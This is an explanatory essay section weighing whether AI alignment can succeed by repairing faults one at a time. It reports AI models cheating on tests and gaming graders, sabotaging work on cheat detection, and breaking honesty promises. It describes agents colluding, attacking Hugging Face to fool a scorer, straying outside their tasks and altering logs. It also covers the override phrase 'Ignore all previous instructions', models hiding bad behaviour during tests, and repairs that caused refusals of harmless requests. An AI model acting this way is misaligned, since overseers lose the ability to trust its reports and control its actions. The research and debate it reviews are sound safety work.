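Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, compared the same models with and without a patch, which was an instruction not to cheat. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 attempts checked individually. The models cheated 33.0% of the time with no warning and 8.5% of the time with a list of forbidden methods and a threat of automatic failure, although four models cheated more often when told not to.

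The remaining cheating also shifted from looking up answers online to probing the computers that ran the test. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy pattern, but it doesn't prove that models switched from one method to the other. If the warning stopped most of the online searches and had no effect on the probing, probing would make up a larger share of the remaining cheating even if no model had switched.

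### Good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour in agent tasks

A patch can also work where the developer applied it and fail elsewhere. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help write software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

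The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, which consisted mostly of chat-like conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. A developer who tested the patched model only in conversation would have thought the problem was gone.

Three remedies worked better. One was to prevent the cheating, for example by repairing the tests. Another was to make the safety training more varied, so that it covered more than chat. The third, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The likely explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking rules learns to break rules in general, and giving it permission to cheat limits what it learns to cheating.

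Inoculation prompting is an unusual patch because it leaves the original exploit in place and limits what the model learns from it. It is also incomplete. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which models still generalised in undesirable ways.

### Suppressed passages from books

Further training can also undo a patch. Developers use training and filters to keep their models from reciting copyrighted books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a customer trains such a model for their own purpose. They gave GPT-4o short summaries of passages from 81 books and asked it to write each passage in full. Before the further training, it never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of the original.

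They then trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into prose, as a company making a writing assistant might. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone made the models reproduce passages, some over 460 words long, by more than 30 unrelated authors. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had about the same effect. Training on machine-written stories had very little effect, which suggests that the real books revived text the models had memorised much earlier.

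Llama 3.1 provides more direct evidence because Meta released this open model both with and without post-training. The version without post-training recited a great deal of memorised text, and the version with it recited almost none. Most of the recitation returned after Liu and colleagues trained the post-trained version on Murakami, so the patch had hidden the memorised text without erasing it.

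Liu and colleagues also report that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026) disputes this figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objecting that Liu and colleagues counted any match of five words or more, when researchers in the field normally require about 37. They also pooled 100 attempts at every passage, which produced roughly a hundred times as much text as the book contains. Many short phrases would match by coincidence, and others could come from the wording of the summaries.

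Liu and colleagues did compare their results with unrelated books, and found far fewer matches. This comparison controls for common phrases, but not for wording that leaked from the summaries. Their breakdown supports Cooper on the main point. When they trained on one author and tested on others, matches covered 48.5% of the text on average, but only 5.6% of the matched words, or roughly 3% of the text, were in runs of more than 50 words. The share was much higher for a few famous books, and long runs covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

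Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine, and they are enough to show that training can bring back what a patch suppressed. The patch still contains the problem for most users, who use the ordinary chatbot. The developer loses that protection when it lets customers retrain the model, or perhaps when it retrains the model itself for another reason.

### Learning to please the grader

All these repairs rely on the assumption that a model which passes more tests behaves more as its developer wants. It might instead have learned to do what graders reward, which Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

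Højmark and colleagues therefore made graders' and users' preferences conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which graders prefer one style of programming and users prefer the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy adopts the style that its documents attribute to graders, the model is favoring graders over users. The researchers checked the method on models that they had deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leaders, and it identified the right group each time.

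They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one run of reinforcement learning. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish a programming task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes graders reward finishing the task | Believes graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
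| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was extremely honest or extremely dishonest, depending on whether it predicted that honesty would be rewarded. Across 14 programming tests, later versions also sided more with graders against users and developers, though the trend varied in strength between tests. Teaching another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

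These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the released model may have behaved better. But safety training could fail in a way that tests would miss. If a developer penalises a reward-seeking model for lying in one situation, the model may learn only that graders dislike lying there. If it correctly predicts what every grader wants, it gets full marks and the developer sees nothing to correct. A reader of Stuart Armstrong's post on learning from patches had the same worry.

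Nobody has to reward this habit directly for it to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses such side effects with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let *s* measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, *T* the average of *s* over all the model's answers, and *ω* the factor by which one step of training multiplies an answer's probability. Then

change in *T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

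The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability, whatever the reason. Suppose 10% of a model's answers include reasoning about its grader, and those answers succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training multiplies an answer's probability in proportion to its success rate, the share that includes such reasoning rises to 11.8% after one round and 81% after twenty.

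More varied training may make this worse. Suppose a trick that works on only one kind of task raises success there from 50% to 70%. If all twenty rounds use that task, training multiplies the odds of the trick by more than 800 and the odds of thinking about the grader by 38. If the twenty rounds cover ten kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick gets two rounds and its odds double. Thinking about the grader helps with every task, so its odds still grow 38-fold.

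*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model, in which enough variety in training lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which predicts that for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, including reward-seeking. These are theoretical predictions. The o3 results do not test the effect of variety, because they compare earlier and later stages of a single run.

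The prediction is awkward because variety also made the repairs hold up. MacDiarmid and colleagues needed more varied safety training to correct the model outside chat, and Chen and colleagues' agents needed several tests to find methods that also worked on other tests. Variety works against a model that has learned a narrow trick for one test, but not against one that works out what each new grader rewards. Chen and colleagues' held-out tests and audits make it unlikely that their repairs rely on a narrow trick. They did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training during which o3 came to side more with its grader.

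## The dispute over aligning AI fix by fix, 2025 to 2026

Few people in the field deny that developers can repair many faults in today's models. The dispute is about whether the same method will keep working on much more capable systems, which may recognise what the repairs are for.

### The case for patching

In his July 2026 essay *AI Alignment is the Default*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker compares alignment to aviation safety. No grand theory explains why aeroplanes crash. When metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require inspections, which prevent further crashes of that kind. Engineers can also act before a crash, by testing in advance, building in redundancy and watching for warning signs. If somebody invented flying saucers, engineers would use the same methods on them, but they could do little before they had a saucer to test. Decker expects the same to be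 true of AI.

Decker was arguing against *AI 2040*, a plan in which AI developers around the world halt at a high level of capability and use their systems to study alignment before continuing. He doubts that a halt would achieve much, because he thinks alignment research consists of fixing particular bugs and can't discover anything deep without contact with the systems themselves. He cites the LessWrong writers of the 2000s, who foresaw that an AI might do things its makers didn't want but imagined a discrete program and didn't anticipate machine learning. He also expects a delay to help less careful companies catch up.

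One reader replied that under the plan, researchers would be working on real and very capable systems, and every company would be slowed at once. That is a fair answer, at least if governments can enforce the plan, but it doesn't address Decker's main claim that alignment will happen by default. Developers use the same techniques to make a model write working code and to stop it hurting people, so in his view "an aligned AI is simply a capable one". They can also have AIs monitor other AIs. Decker compares this to a dictatorship that can read its citizens' motives, and he would expect such a dictatorship to last.

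AI companies defend gradual release on similar grounds. OpenAI, which calls its version iterative deployment, once thought of advanced AI as arriving at a single moment. It now expects a series of steadily stronger systems, with lessons from each helping to make the next one safe. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* is gloomier, arguing that even if nobody can solve alignment, developers might still learn to catch and fix misalignment. Just as bumpers along the gutters keep a beginner's bowling ball on course, a developer needs safeguards that let it correct course after building, or even releasing, a misaligned model.

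In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says AI companies' safety efforts are woefully inadequate for superintelligence, but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Another of Decker's readers noticed that optimists and pessimists both expect future AI to behave much like current AI, only smarter, but disagree about whether current AI reliably does what people want. If so, evidence about current systems should change some minds.

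### Alexander's reply and the Hugging Face incident

The blogger Scott Alexander answered with a thought experiment in which Decker falls into Hell and demons enslave him. The demons are slow and mostly less intelligent than he is, but he has no hope of fighting them. They beat him when he makes mistakes and beat him harder when he tries to escape, and after a while he stops doing either. The demons then plan to create ten million human slaves with superhuman strength. When Decker asks how they will prevent a revolt, they say that beatings have worked so far and that they will deal with new problems as they appear.

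The demons' evidence is accurate, but all of it comes from a time when Decker couldn't win. He would have behaved the same way whether the beatings had removed his wish to escape or only taught him to wait. Alexander thinks developers face the same uncertainty when they penalise a model for misbehaving. A child punished for stealing cookies might learn to respect the rule or just to avoid getting caught.

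This argument applies only to a system that can gain something by avoiding correction, unlike an aeroplane with a cracked engine part. Alexander cites an incident from July 2026 as evidence that AI agents can gain this way.

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skill and had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, many about ways to cheat. On July 11, some of the agents began attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. About 700 agents took part, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

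The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so expecting one was enough to make the agents start hiding evidence. Alexander asks whether aeroplanes ever falsify their flight recorders. He also notes that OpenAI had spotted odd traffic in June and closed an earlier channel between agents without working out what was going on. In July agents found a better channel, which is roughly what the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy predicts.

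Alexander has reservations about this evidence. The agents took few steps to hide their actions from people and never discussed moving to unmonitored computers. METR also found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. AI companies seem determined to remove impossible tasks from their tests, so later models may not learn to cheat in this way. Alexander cites research suggesting that bad habits from this kind of training don't immediately spread to other settings. He is therefore less worried about one faulty test than about training as a whole pushing models towards unintended goals. He places AI somewhere between aeroplanes and people, and says nobody knows exactly where.

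It is also unclear how much safety training most of the agents had received. Alexander says they misbehaved despite the best current techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, had certainly received safety training, but METR attributes only about 5% of the activity to it. The main participant was an internal OpenAI model. METR understood that OpenAI had neither built it to misbehave nor trained it only to be helpful, which suggests that it had some safety training but doesn't show how much.

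A defender of patching could treat the incident as a fault to repair, with OpenAI removing the impossible tasks, separating the agents properly and carrying on. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests is consistent with such repairs working. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was much more alarmed, writing that compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. METR's report can't settle the disagreement, because it covers about a week of activity and does not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs.

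### Lessons from computer security

Some researchers accept that developers must keep fixing faults but doubt that fixes alone are enough. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare safety training to the arms race between hackers and software companies. An attacker finds a prompt that gets a harmful answer, the developer trains the model to refuse it, and the same request then works in another language or a simple cipher. The phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the system prompts of OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024.

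Williams-King and colleagues trace this weakness to the design of language models, which receive the developer's instructions and the user's text as one stream. Programs written in C and C++ have a similar flaw, in that an attacker can sometimes get the computer to run data as code. The memory-handling errors that make such attacks possible account for about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities. Decades of defences have not stopped these errors, but newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them. A change of design, like this one or eBay's rule on rating buyers, can eliminate problems that patches only contain.

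For systems whose failure would be catastrophic, Williams-King and colleagues want formal methods, which aim to guarantee how a system will behave. They also cite NASA's standards. Ordinary professional software has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines. NASA knew what one 400,000-line program was supposed to do, and still spent about $30 million a year on it, or $75 per line, to reduce the rate to 0.01. That rate means about four bugs in the whole program instead of 6,000 to 20,000.

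Nobody can yet define exactly what makes an answer harmless. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, raised this problem in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2024 talk to alignment researchers. For example, no known formula identifies every answer that explains how to build a bomb. His own field has the much simpler goal of making software label pictures correctly even when someone has tampered with them. An attacker can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people see no difference, but a good classifier calls it guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini said researchers had made very limited progress after more than 9,000 papers in ten years. The best defences had seemed to be improving steadily in 2020, but then levelled off.

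The contest had converged at a high level of harm, in the terms used for spam filters. Researchers had also overestimated how well their patches worked because they tested them with weak attacks. One defence from a leading security conference kept its classifier almost perfectly accurate against its creators' own attack. Carlini changed a single character in the attack's code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

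Carlini thought text might be easier to defend than images because attackers can change it in fewer ways, but he thought a defence would be harder to check. He could assess an image defence in two days and knew of nobody who could assess one for a language model that quickly. His field may also have made its problem too hard by giving attackers full access to the classifier. ChatGPT's users don't have that access, and OpenAI can ban them. Carlini advised alignment researchers to look for goals they could reach without first solving his field's problem.

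### Whether safeguards fail together

Decker relies on redundancy to catch what a single safeguard misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how much redundancy AI developers have. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail in the same situations.

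Even a partial overlap in the safeguards' weaknesses can greatly increase the risk. If there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten safeguards, the overall risk is at least 1%, a hundred million times the figure for independent failures. An eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would not reduce that 1%.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three techniques fit easily into current practice. Developers can train a model on people's ratings, train it on another AI's ratings, or use a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

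- The model's abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour.
- Judging the model's work is about as hard as doing it.
- The model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

A developer who used all three would have much less protection than three independent safeguards could provide. A more promising combination is debate, in which two AIs expose each other's errors to a judge, and direct changes to a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that each covers most of the other's weaknesses, but that both remain vulnerable to dangerous generalisation.

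These are theoretical judgements, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. They also left out safety testing and the monitoring of finished models, which are central to Decker's case. Monitoring might fail independently of training, but the failures would be less independent if the monitor were a similar model that cooperated with the one it watched. In the Hugging Face incident, more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours, which shows that agents can readily cooperate. But nobody had assigned any of them to report the others, so the incident doesn't show whether a monitor would join in.

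### Faults found and faults fixed

Even good repairs are of limited use if they arrive much more slowly than discoveries. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, uses powerful AI models to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic reports flaws in open-source programs to the people who maintain them and keeps a public ledger. Kevin Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, presents an analysis of the figures for November 2 by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck:

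| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by AI | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Confirmed as real and distinct | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

On these figures, maintainers had fixed about one in 23 of the flaws they knew about. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

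Part of the delay comes before anyone starts a repair. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company's staff had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate flaws by October. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything, so those maintainers have to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, analysed 34 reports from the project and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

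However, the ledger understates the repairs because it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. AI developers resemble these companies more than they resemble open-source volunteers, because the firm that looks for faults in a model also retrains it.

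AI could also write the repairs, but its repairs have been unreliable. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious vulnerabilities. The models often blocked only some routes to a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better. But anyone checking a software patch can at least rerun the original attack, whereas a developer who has trained a model not to deceive people has no single attack to rerun.

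### Seeing a failure and undoing it

Most spam and vandalism is visible to somebody, although the Seigenthaler hoax went unnoticed for months. Decker hopes that AI monitors will detect other models' motives. Developers have an advantage over spam researchers in this. METR's team obtained the written reasoning from about 1,300 agent runs, a more complete record of an opponent's plans than any spam researcher had. But the record was so large that the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

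Williams-King and colleagues doubt that tests will reveal enough. Malicious software often checks whether it is running in an analyst's test environment and hides its malicious behavior if it is. A capable model might do the same if, for example, it detected that it had no internet connection.

Moderators also had clues that chatbot developers mostly lack. According to *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, social media companies could often spot misinformation by how quickly and in what pattern people shared it, which abusers found harder to disguise than words. Private chatbot conversations have no such sharing pattern, though companies can still compare behaviour across accounts.

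Wikipedia could tolerate vandalism because anyone could easily undo it, and OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day. The approach in *Putting up Bumpers* depends on developers still being able to reverse their mistakes. But *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* describes the worry that nobody would get a second chance with a system able and inclined to take over the world. Aviation engineers always had a second chance, because they could improve the next aeroplane after a crash. Even so, Orville Wright crashed during an early demonstration and killed his passenger, and airlines took decades to become safe.

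Decker worries more about people ordering AI to do harm than about AI destroying humanity on its own, which does not particularly concern him. On either his view or the pessimists', patching would not help after an irreversible failure, so they disagree largely about how likely such a failure is. Some damage is irreversible even if the developer stays in control. For example, OpenAI can shut down its agents, but that does not undo a break-in at another company.

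### What an attempt costs and what a patch teaches

Defenders made progress against spam by making it less profitable, most dramatically through the banks that handled spammers' payments. Someone attacking a chatbot only has to type another prompt, and Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers will keep winning as long as attacks require far fewer resources than defences. Gray Swan measured a 2.9% success rate for attempts to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's biological-weapons safeguards. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and a developer may notice and ban the account first.

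A model may lose nothing by gaming its own tests. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident gave up on their own tasks so that the others could learn how the scorer worked, whereas few spammers would bankrupt themselves to help a competitor. However, Chen and colleagues' automated researchers have made repairs cheaper, which supports Decker's expectation that AI will do much of the work of aligning AI.

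A new filter rule doesn't change a spammer's motives, and nobody could retrain a spammer to lose interest in money. Further training, however, changes the AI model itself. This may be the most important difference, and people draw opposite conclusions from it. Decker is optimistic because developers are training AI to pursue the goals they want.

Alexander thinks training favours cheating without getting caught, because developers reward models for passing tests, including some that no honest model could pass, and penalise them for getting caught cheating. OpenAI's o3 behaved similarly late in its training, when its honesty depended heavily on what it expected graders to reward. But that version had received no safety training. Alexander also accepts that training might still produce real virtue.

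### Honest users and the speed of change

If alignment and capability are the same thing, as Decker argues, honest users should lose nothing when a developer makes a model safer. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) partly accepts the related argument that customers will pay for safety as AI takes on critical work. Dung and Mai expect a "safety tax", usually some loss of performance. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world without pursuing goals, is among the techniques with the fewest weaknesses in their comparison. But it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and they doubt that competing companies would accept that.

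*Speed-Running Content Moderation* warns that filters which refuse too many questions will revive the old disputes over deleted posts. It recommends focusing mainly on training good judgement and using filters on answers as a last resort. That would spare honest users many false positives, if training can produce that judgement. Chen and colleagues' automated repairs have already caused such false positives, sometimes producing models that refused harmless requests.

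SpamAssassin's developers could work slowly because many spammers kept using old methods. AI models change much faster. According to Anthropic, language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. A patch that works on one model may soon have to work on a far more capable successor, and that is when Yudkowsky expected patches to fail.

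In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by calling for slower growth in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. The technology writer Michael Parekh, in *AI* (2026), puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days.

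Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Quartz (2026) reported in June that he has also used the comparison with aviation, but to argue for binding safety rules. Decker's example depends on such rules, since regulators had to make engine inspections compulsory. Amodei worries that governments move too slowly to write them, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares politicians to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

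Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days, which could grow longer over time, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needed to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. Häggström imagines six more generations of models after rapid self-improvement begins. Waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks in total, while the proposed legal wait would add about 12 to 18 months.

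How much that would help depends on the fault. Chen and colleagues' agents found useful repairs within two days, so even 60 days should be ample for many faults that a developer has noticed and can measure. A longer wait also gives testers more chance to notice faults, but it may achieve little if the model behaves well whenever it detects a test. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Decker objects that delay gives companies that care less about safety time to catch up. A law binding every American developer would partly answer this objection, but it would not slow developers in other countries.
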